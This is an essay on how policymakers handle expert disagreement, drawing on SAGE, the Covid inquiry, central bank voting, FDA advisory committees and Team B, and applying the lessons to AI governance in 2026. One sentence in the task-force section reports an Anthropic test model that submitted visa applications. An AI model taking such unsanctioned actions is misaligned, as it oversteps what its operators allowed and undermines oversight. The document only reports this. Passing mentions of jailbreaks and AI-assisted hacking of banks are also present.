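A single view makes it harder for a minister to shop around for a congenial scientist. It also hides disagreement, which can be costly if the common position is wrong. On 16 March 2020 SAGE's minutes said that British cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later they put the doubling time for patients in intensive care at three to four days. The difference is large over a fortnight:

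Doubling every 5.5 days: 2^(14/5.5) = about 6 times as many cases

Doubling every 3.5 days: 2^(14/3.5) = 16 times as many

Steven Riley, a modeller at Imperial College London, argued in a paper for the modelling subgroup in the second week of March that Britain should bring in strict measures at once. SAGE's advice to ministers that week did not recommend them. Outsiders could not see the disagreement because SAGE only began to publish its minutes at the end of May.

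### September 2020

By September infections were rising again, and the official estimate of R was 1.1 to 1.4. On Sunday 20 September the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, held a video meeting with scientists who disagreed about what to do. Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist, and Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine, both at Oxford, doubted the case for new national restrictions. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, had led his country's response through the spring without a lockdown. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and a member of SAGE, wanted tough measures quickly.

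SAGE met the next day. Its list of measures to consider began with a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back down. The list also included working from home, a ban on visiting other households indoors, the closure of all bars, restaurants and indoor gyms, and online teaching at universities. On 22 September Johnson told people to work from home if they could, and told pubs and restaurants to close at 10 p.m. He took up almost nothing else on SAGE's list. SAGE's advice became public on 12 October, and a second national lockdown began on 5 November.

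At the Sunday meeting, opponents answered the same question in front of the person who had to decide, which has mostly not happened in American hearings on AI. But three of the outside speakers were known for their doubts about lockdowns, a position with little support on SAGE, so Johnson may have misjudged how opinion was divided. It is hard to say how much the meeting mattered, because Sunak was worried about the economy and Johnson already disliked lockdowns.

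Some claims in the dispute could be checked. Gupta had said in May that the epidemic was on its way out in Britain because many more people had been infected than officials thought. Imperial College's REACT survey found antibodies in about 6% of adults in England in early summer and 4.4% in September. Gupta replied that antibodies fade and that people can have other kinds of immunity. This was a fair point about the test, but that winter's deaths counted against her prediction. About 42,000 people in the UK had died within 28 days of a positive test by the time of the meeting, and more than 80,000 others had by the end of March.

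The government's advisers had a mixed record too. On 21 September Vallance and Whitty showed on television that if cases doubled every week, there would be about 50,000 a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. They called this an illustration, not a prediction. Recorded cases in mid-October were about a third of that figure, but deaths reached about 400 a day by mid-November. On 31 October they showed a scenario with up to 4,000 deaths a day. Heneghan pointed out that it was several weeks old and had already proved far too high for October, though the second wave killed far more people than lockdown sceptics had expected.

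### Two declarations

Gupta, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October 2020, at the offices of a free-market institute in Massachusetts. Ten days later a group of researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. Both texts were about a page long and collected signatures.

| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
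|---|---|---|
| Policy | People at low risk resume normal life; the state protects the vulnerable | Suppress infections in the whole population until vaccines and treatments arrive |
| Immunity | Infections among people at low risk will build herd immunity | No evidence that infection gives lasting protection |
| Shielding the vulnerable | Feasible, for example by testing care-home staff often and delivering groceries to retired people | Not feasible; up to 30% of people in some regions are vulnerable |
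| Signatures | Eventually more than 900,000, mostly from the public | Eventually about 7,000, from researchers and health workers |

A minister could learn very little from the signatures about how scientists were divided. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so a view that only one in a thousand holds could still attract 9,000 signatures. Sky News found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the declaration's early signatories, but even with the fake names removed, nobody would have known how many people had read either text and declined to sign.

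The two camps were also similarly eminent. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who had criticised lockdowns, compared their leading signatories in *BMJ Open* in 2022. By his measure, 21 of the declaration's 47 (45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44%) were among the most cited scientists in their fields.

A list of signatories can show that some qualified people hold a view, which is useful when officials deny that any do. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, described the declaration in an email as the work of "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. He may have been right about the argument, but he had no count of opinion to support the word "fringe".

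A minister needed to know whether anyone could shield old people who lived with their families or depended on carers while the virus spread freely around them, and when a vaccine would arrive. On shielding, the declaration offered a few examples but no tested plan. It also argued that keeping general restrictions until a vaccine arrived would do irreparable damage, which is far more plausible if the wait is three years than if it is three months. Neither text gave a date or a probability for a vaccine, although postponing an infection until the spring was worth more if vaccines were close. Pfizer announced its trial results on 9 November, and Britain began vaccinating on 8 December.

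### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It covered the years before the pandemic, when Britain had prepared mainly for influenza. Hallett found that ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion and had not challenged what they did hear. The advisory groups had too little freedom to express dissent, and groupthink often undermined their advice. The problem went beyond a few timid individuals, because the experts were answering narrow questions from officials about a particular kind of pandemic.

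Hallett recommended that the British government and the devolved administrations use red teams, groups appointed to argue against a plan or assessment, to examine the evidence, policies and advice on preparing for national emergencies. She said their members should come from outside government and the civil service. In January 2025 the government accepted the case for more challenge of this kind, but it was more reserved about her proposal for a permanent independent body to advise on preparedness and check the government's work. The red-team recommendation covered planning for emergencies, so it would not by itself put a designated opponent in SAGE meetings during an emergency.

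The second report, in November 2025, covered the decisions of 2020 to 2022. Hallett praised SAGE for producing good advice very quickly, but found that ministers had not given it clear objectives. She wanted SAGE to recruit its experts openly. She severely criticised the timing of the first lockdown. According to modelling that she accepted, a lockdown a week earlier in March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. She also criticised the weak measures of that autumn.

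Ministers had often told the public that they were "following the science". Whitty told the Inquiry that he and Vallance had welcomed the phrase at first but soon found it "a millstone round our necks". The phrase implied that scientists were making the decisions, so they took the blame. It was also untrue in September 2020, when Johnson chose much milder measures than SAGE had advised. He was entitled to do that, because a lockdown involves a judgement about jobs, schooling and liberty on which epidemiologists have no special authority. But voters could not hold him to account while the advice was secret.

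### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump began his response to the AI alarm of September 2026 with the companies, whose executives met at the White House on 29 September for what he called a "morally binding" agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Dario Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord's name reflects an order Trump signed the same day telling federal agencies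 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

Trump said he had found "a lot of commonality" among the executives. As with Ford's show of hands, the president had invited the people who agreed, and the text they agreed on committed them to little. Amodei and Jensen Huang disagree sharply about the danger, yet both men's companies could sign, so Trump could not learn from the accord which of them was right.

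On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for.

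The deadline is around 12 February 2027, counted from the first official meeting on 15 October. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) described how the work is divided. Michael's committee handles reporting and response, Kupor's handles critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's handles law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on carrying out the accord. Michael is to develop a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

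Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", and did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The companies have to supply the incident reports, and it is unclear how much of them outside researchers will see.

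Another body will study the disputed science. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The study will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third includes the question on which Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree most.

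Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST with Michael Kratsios, another White House adviser, will lead the study. In September Sacks told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and a member of the task force, complained of "alarmism without solutions" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). When an interviewer raised the executives' calls for regulation, Bessent said, "Well, then they should slow down."

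Sacks and Yoshua Bengio have both taken sides, but the contributors to Bengio's report include prominent opponents of his view. PCAST can have up to 24 members, and Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's appointments included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The chief executives of two companies that signed the accord therefore sit on the body that will assess the risks. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) observed that the members seemed more narrowly focused on developing technology than those of earlier councils.

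Scientists who disagree with Sacks have no obvious way to make their views heard. In his announcement, Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Researchers could take part through a public interest group or a company, but he did not list them separately. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 gives them slightly more access, because it requires councils such as PCAST to have a fair balance of viewpoints, hold most meetings in public and let outsiders submit written statements. Councils do not have to answer those statements, whereas IPCC authors must reply to every comment.

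The government also has its own scientists at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety and standards. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. Closer contact could bring test results to decision-makers sooner, but it could also make staff reluctant to report findings that contradict President Trump, who has called the warnings of AI doom a hoax.

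The arrangement is better than the swine flu programme in one respect, because its 120-day limit forces somebody to revisit the question. The leaders could use the limit better by asking, as Alexander did, which incidents or test results before February would persuade them that voluntary controls are not enough. They have not announced any such criteria.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union arranged for scientists to advise its AI regulator before any emergency arose. Its AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under rules that the Commission adopted in March 2025, the panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission chooses them for their expertise and considers the balance of countries and sexes. Members must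 be independent of AI developers, which excludes Zuckerberg and Huang, and must declare their interests.

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". Members can send one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the law's strictest category, models with "systemic risk", but hasn't been classified there. They must set out the facts and their reasons. The Commission informs a board of national representatives and can then demand documents from the developer, test the model or order the developer to reduce the risk. Members can also ask the Commission to request information they need from a company. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it could be criticised for ignoring a reasoned warning if the danger proved real.

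The panel needs a simple majority to send an alert. This makes sense for a finding that people will quote as the opinion of European science, but it is a high threshold for an alarm. If 25 of 60 experts suspected that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would lose the vote and the regulator might receive no alert, even though an alert usually just leads to a closer look at first. A lower threshold, such as a third of the members, would produce more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. The Commission's usual rules for expert groups let members who vote against an opinion attach their reasons to it. If the panel follows the same rules, members who opposed an alert that was sent can explain why, but members who wanted to send one and were outvoted would have no alert to attach their reasons to.

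There is little record by which to judge the panel. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and no qualified alert appears to have become public by early December, even after the Hugging Face incident. The members may have thought the AI Office already knew enough, since an alert adds little when a break-in has been widely reported. An alert would be more useful when specialists notice a danger in a model before any incident occurs.

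## Committees that vote and publish dissent: central banks and drug regulators

Some public bodies routinely record disagreement, unlike SAGE, which gave ministers a single view, and the EU's panel, which sends an alert only if a majority wants one. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts written questions to outside experts who vote in public. Both have long voting records that outsiders can check.

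### How the Monetary Policy Committee decides

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets the interest rate that influences borrowing costs across the British economy, aiming to meet the government's inflation target, currently 2%. Euromoney's *Monetary Policy Committee (MPC)* lists the nine members: the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outsiders whom the chancellor appoints. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote. Members serve fixed terms and do not represent any group, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee*.

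The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee meets eight times a year. Bank staff brief all nine members on the latest data. The members then discuss what the data mean, debate the interest rate, and vote. Each has one vote, and the governor has a second only to break a tie. *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act requires the minutes to record how each member voted. Since 2015 the Bank has published the minutes with the decision, and since November 2025 they have included a paragraph from each member giving reasons. The Bank publishes full transcripts after eight years.

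In August 2025 four members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee wanted to keep the rate at 4.25%, four wanted to cut it by a quarter of a point, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted to cut it by half a point. No option had a majority, so the committee voted a second time, for the first time in its history, and Taylor backed the smaller cut. The published minutes show that he had preferred the larger one. The governor can also be outvoted, as Mervyn King first was in August 2005.

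### The Federal Reserve's dots

At the US Federal Reserve, 19 officials discuss interest rates but only 12 vote at any one time. The Fed names dissenting voters and says briefly what they wanted. Four times a year it also publishes a chart with anonymous dots showing the interest rate each of the 19 officials thinks appropriate at the end of each of the next few years.

By custom, few members vote against the chair. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that he came to imagine two red chairs at the table and that only the people in them could dissent. The custom weakened in 2025. That December the committee cut rates by 9 votes to 3, with two members wanting no cut and one wanting a larger one. Six of the 19 dots, which are officials' anonymous rate projections, were above the new rate for the end of 2025, so these projections showed more opposition to the cut than the vote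 did. Outsiders cannot match the dots to names, and so cannot check which officials' judgement was better, until the transcripts are published five years later.

Anonymity may make officials more candid. But a legislator who wants to learn whose judgement to trust on AI needs names, and the British system provides them immediately.

### Experiments with student central bankers

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, left its committee thinking that such bodies "tend to adopt compromise positions on difficult questions" and move slowly. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this on Princeton students. In each of 20 sessions, five students ran a simulated economy, sometimes alone and sometimes as a group. They set the interest rate for 20 quarters and tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%, losing a point for every tenth of a percentage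 point by which they missed either target. At some point in the first ten quarters, a change in government spending or taxes pushed unemployment up or down, and the students had to notice this amid random noise and respond.

Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average and individuals 85.3. The groups' first move was in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, against 15.7% for individuals, and groups needed no more data than individuals did before acting. In a second experiment, in which students guessed which colour most of the balls in an electronic urn were, groups had almost the same advantage.

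These results support using committees more than they support recording dissent. Groups that had to be unanimous scored 88.6 and groups that decided by majority scored 88.0, a difference too small to matter. In the urn experiment, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along immediately. Blinder and Morgan later found in *Leadership in Groups* that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four.

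*Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) reports a similar game, run for the Bank of England with 170 London School of Economics students in 34 committees of five. Each member entered a preferred interest rate, and the computer applied the median. Members could see the others' votes but not who had cast them.

Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, but the individual average includes the first four rounds, when the students were still learning. In the last four rounds individuals averaged 51, which narrows the gap to 17 points. Part of the improvement came from using the median, which kept one or two bad players from doing damage. The rest seems to have come from seeing how others voted. Discussion did not help, since committees that could discuss their decisions averaged 67 and those that voted in silence averaged 69.

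A committee chair who has only an hour with five AI researchers might collect their written estimates before anyone speaks. The student experiment is limited evidence for doing so, because the students all wanted the same thing, saw their results after every move, and had no employer or reputation to protect. Lombardelli and her colleagues expect discussion to be worth much more in real policymaking, where the problem is far more complex.

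### What split votes reveal

The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen showed in 2004 that the MPC's votes helped predict its next change in rates, even after taking account of what financial markets already expected. For each meeting, she took the average of the rates members voted for and subtracted the rate the committee set. A negative result means that the losing side wanted lower rates. Other researchers found that votes at Sweden's central bank also helped predict rate changes.

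The vote of November 2025 is an example. Five members voted to keep the rate at 4% and four to cut it to 3.75%:

(5 × 4.00 + 4 × 3.75) / 9 − 4.00 = −0.11

The committee cut the rate to 3.75% at its next meeting.

Gerlach-Kristen's measure predicts what the committee will do later, but it doesn't show that the dissenters were right, since a majority can adopt a minority's mistaken view. It can also miss an important warning. In August 2008, with the rate at 5%, David Blanchflower voted for a quarter-point cut because he expected a recession. Timothy Besley voted for a quarter-point rise because he feared inflation, and the other seven voted for no change. The votes averaged 5%, so the measure was zero. The economy was already shrinking, and by March 2009 the committee had cut the rate to 0.5%.

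Publishing the votes kept Blanchflower's view on record, whereas an average would have hidden it. He had been calling for lower rates since October 2007, often alone, and anyone could read his record when the recession came. Publishing the votes did not make the majority act sooner. A unanimous vote also does not mean that the members are sure. Firrell and Reinold, in *Uncertainty and voting in monetary policy committees*, found that members disagree and dissent about as often when uncertainty is high as at other times.

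### The warning nobody voted on

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, addressed central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that bankers' pay encouraged them to take risks that earned steady profits in most years and caused huge losses in a few. If such losses came, he said, banks might stop trusting one another and lending between them could freeze, as it did in August 2007. The meeting was a celebration of Alan Greenspan's long chairmanship of the Fed. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided", and Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, defended Greenspan's view that modern finance spread risk to those best able to bear it.

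In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the Fund had missed the crisis. It blamed groupthink, a shared belief that a crisis was unlikely in large rich countries, and a culture in which staff feared that strong dissent would hurt their careers. Rajan's speech had not changed the Fund's work programme even though he was its chief economist.

Rajan gave no date or probability, so in 2006 nobody could have proved him right or wrong. But he had identified the mechanism, and supervisors could have investigated it by asking how long each bank could survive if others stopped lending to it. The MPC's open voting did not help, because a voting committee records dissent only on the question before it. MPC members were voting on interest rates, and no committee had to vote on whether banks could lose access to funding.

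### Stress tests and scenarios

After the crisis, regulators made much more use of stress tests, which let them prepare for a disaster without agreeing on its probability. The regulator describes a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Each bank, or the regulator's own model, calculates the losses that would follow and subtracts them from the bank's capital, which absorbs losses. A bank that starts with capital of 12% of its risk-weighted assets and loses five percentage points ends with 7%. If that is below the required minimum, the bank must raise more capital or cut its risks.

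American regulators tested the 19 largest banks in early 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. An economist who expected a quick recovery and one who expected a depression could both accept that instruction. The test's scenario was too mild for 2009, assuming average unemployment of 8.9% when the actual figure was 9.3%. Even so, investors learned which banks needed capital, and most of those banks soon raised it.

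Leaving out the danger that actually occurs is a worse mistake. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it that October. The test measured losses over two years, but Dexia ran into trouble because lenders refused to renew its short-term loans. Choosing scenarios therefore brings back part of the dispute about forecasts, because someone must still decide which disasters are plausible enough to include.

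The Bank of England began using scenarios in interest-rate policy after its forecasts failed. In May 2021 it expected inflation to be close to 2% in two years, but inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022 and was still 8.7% in May 2023. Energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain much of the gap, but a House of Lords committee also blamed a lack of intellectual diversity in central banks. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee vote separately, but they can all make the same mistake if they rely on the same staff and models.

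The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that its forecasts had become less accurate, though no more than other central banks' had, and that some of its software was badly out of date. He recommended giving less prominence to the central forecast and publishing alternative scenarios beside it, to show how the Bank would respond if, for instance, workers demanded higher pay to make up for past inflation. In May 2025 the Bank published two such scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more stubborn inflation.

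A finance ministry could use the same approach for AI. Officials could estimate how slow, steady or accelerating progress would affect tax revenue or unemployment benefits, and choose in advance which measurements they would use to tell which was happening. They would not first have to decide whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

### Votes on drugs

FDA advisory committees answer narrower questions. When the agency is unsure about a drug, it may call a public meeting of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists, usually including a patient representative. The company and the agency's staff publish their analyses beforehand and present them at the meeting, where members of the public can also speak. The agency then asks the committee a written question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a given group of patients. Members vote simultaneously, then each states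 their vote and reasons for the record. Until 2007 they voted one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted.

An advisory committee's vote does not bind the FDA. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and more often when the committee was divided. When it did depart, it was stricter than its advisers three-quarters of the time.

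When the FDA disagreed with its advisers about the safety of products already on sale, however, it was usually less cautious than they were. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* reports that the FDA differed from its advisers after 13 of 27 meetings on the safety of such products, and in 12 of those cases it failed to take a safety measure, such as adding a warning, within a year. A regulator may find it easier to keep a product off the market than to restrict one that people already use. If the same holds for AI, experts' warnings would have more influence before a model's release than after it.

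*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and followed them for longer. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. But the agency approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, usually years later and without asking the advisers about the new evidence. The number of meetings it called also fell, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

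Agreement with the agency does not measure accuracy. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may guess what the agency will do anyway, or that the agency may set up the committee to get the answer it wants. The last possibility is hard to dismiss, since *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the voters were temporary members. A majority of the temporary members agreed with the FDA's later action in 87.5% of cases, compared with 80.7% for a majority of the permanent members, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

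The wording of the question also matters. For some cancer drugs, the FDA asked whether approval should "be delayed" until a trial had finished, so a member could think a drug probably worked and still vote against immediate approval. In November 2020 the agency asked whether one favourable trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. Despite the vote, the FDA approved the drug seven months later because it reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, an argument the committee had not been asked to vote on. Three advisers resigned. Because the record was public, anyone could see that the FDA had changed the question. The maker gave up the drug in 2024.

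### Bank supervisors and Mythos

In April 2026 bank supervisors had to respond to a disputed capability claim within days. Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including flaws in every major operating system and browser. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems. Stanciuc's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026) later revealed that the regulator had named the model in an April email to banks' technology chiefs.

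British authorities went furthest in endorsing the claim. In a joint statement in May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, wrote that the hacking abilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost. They did not say which tasks they meant, how often the models succeeded or how good the practitioner was.

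Many practitioners thought officials were overreacting. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep. He called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said nobody had shown how its abilities would translate to real-world use. A researcher with early access said that for months or years AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle, and that the hard part was fixing them without breaking anything. The researcher conceded that Mythos would help less skilled attackers because it needed less skilful instructions than earlier models. The writer Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that early independent tests made it look like an older Anthropic model tuned for a few benchmarks.

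The supervisors' advice depended much less on Mythos than their language did. The British statement told firms to repair flaws faster, check their suppliers, limit access to their networks and prepare to recover from attacks, but added no new requirements. Evans could agree with all of that, and if fixing bugs is the bottleneck, as the researcher said, the advice addressed the right problem. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) also told banks to hurry, while American regulators had set no formal expectations.

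Their concern had grown by October. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing for better recovery plans because they feared serious disruption would come sooner than they had previously expected. That month the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. The attack is evidence against the view that the danger was remote, but it does not prove that the models outperform skilled hackers, who also break into banks without AI.

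The Bank of England then turned to stress testing, which does not require it to settle the argument. A bank that cannot restore its payments after a cyberattack has a problem whether the attacker is a person or a machine. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported in November that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and disruption. It is also preparing an exercise in which the authorities respond to several incidents at once.

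### A question for AI experts to vote on

A voting committee could still have improved on the British statement, because the authorities' claim about skilled practitioners affects how much banks need to spend and how quickly. A precise version might read:

> Does the evidence before the committee show that an AI system now on general sale could take control of the payment system of a British bank that meets current security rules, in at least one attempt in ten, for less than £10,000 an attempt and with no human help after the first instruction?

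With this wording, members would vote on the point that Evans and the authorities dispute. Both sides could accept a model's results on a laboratory network and still disagree about whether it would succeed against a real bank, where staff are watching for intruders. Members would vote simultaneously and publish their names and reasons. Those who voted no would have to say whether they thought the system incapable or the evidence too thin, since a bank should react differently to each. Every member could also give a probability that the answer will be yes for a freely downloadable model by the end of 2027, and others could later score these forecasts for accuracy.

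MPC members argue about what the figures mean, but they start from the same official statistics. An AI committee would lack that advantage because much of the best evidence on AI belongs to the companies. It would need a right to see test results, including those on unreleased models, before its votes meant much.

Members of the MPC also see a new inflation figure every month. A committee judging claims about AI hacking could get feedback nearly as fast. British authorities already run a scheme, CBEST, in which approved testers attack banks' live systems with the banks' consent, and an AI system could attempt the same attacks under supervision. But a committee that voted every quarter on whether AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028 would learn who had been right only at the end, unless it also voted on intermediate steps.

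Independent members would be the hardest to find, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers or campaign for restrictions. The FDA partly addresses this problem by letting the company present its evidence and take questions but not vote. The MPC's fixed terms end at different times, which makes it harder for a chancellor to replace all the outsiders at once. An AI committee would need at least that much protection from the minister it advises.

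## Adversarial review: red teams, counter-reports and structured confrontation

Experts who vote separately, like the members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, can still share a mistake. Adversarial review is a way to look for such mistakes by giving someone the task, access and standing to attack a claim properly before officials rely on it. It takes four main forms.

| Form | Who appoints the critics | What the critics can see | Who has to answer them |
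|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The group's leader, from inside the group | Whatever the group sees | The group, in the same meeting |
| Rival team with its own report | Usually the official who will use the result | Ideally all the evidence, including secret evidence | Often nobody, unless the rules require a reply |
| Cross-examination before neutral judges | Each side picks its experts; a court or agency picks the judges | Both sides' evidence | The opposing experts, then the judges in written reasons |
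| Adversarial collaboration | An organiser recruits both camps | Shared evidence and each other's reasoning | Each camp answers the other |

The red teams that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called for would be rival teams. The outside groups that review AI developers' risk reports are also rival teams, but each developer decides what its reviewers see.

### Devil's advocates

Asking one member of a group to argue against the others takes little effort, and it seems to be better than no adversarial review. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups of business students who used a devil's advocate made better recommendations about a company's problems than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups, however, were happier with the process and accepted their decisions more readily.

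Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read the other group members' arguments, which the researchers had scripted. Two of these members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a member called B wanted a high award. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical either way.

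Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered it from more angles, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly found more reasons for what they already believed. In a second experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent again did better, whether or not participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion.

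In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter helps even when wrong, because a majority draws its power from being unanimous.

Her experiments measured thoughts and proposals, which are weaker evidence than correct decisions. But Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 among employees and managers choosing what to read before a business decision. Real disagreement did more than an assigned advocate to stop groups from selecting only articles that supported their first choice. A minister who wants to hear the case against expecting rapid AI progress should therefore invite someone who believes it, such as Arvind Narayanan, rather than ask an official to argue it.

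### Team B

In 1976 President Ford's intelligence advisory board suspected, with some reason, that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. In the 1960s the agency had repeatedly predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets went on to deploy. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let three outside teams see the agency's secret evidence and write rival estimates. One team studied Soviet air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and the third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet aims.

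Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Daniel Graham, a retired general. Team B acknowledged in its report that officials had chosen people known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat. The team concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

After the government declassified the report in 1992, the arms-control specialist Anne Hessing Cahn compared the estimates with later evidence. Team B had expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It had also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound. It suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway because its absence was hard to understand, a claim that no observation could have counted against.

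An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency, too, had substantially overestimated the growth of Soviet strategic forces in every year from 1974 to 1986. A team that suspected exaggeration might have caught this, but nobody appointed one.

Team B was nevertheless influential. Its views reached the newspapers within weeks, the official estimate that winter was more pessimistic than earlier ones, and several members later advised Ronald Reagan. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the team had represented only one segment of expert opinion.

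### The climate red team of 2017

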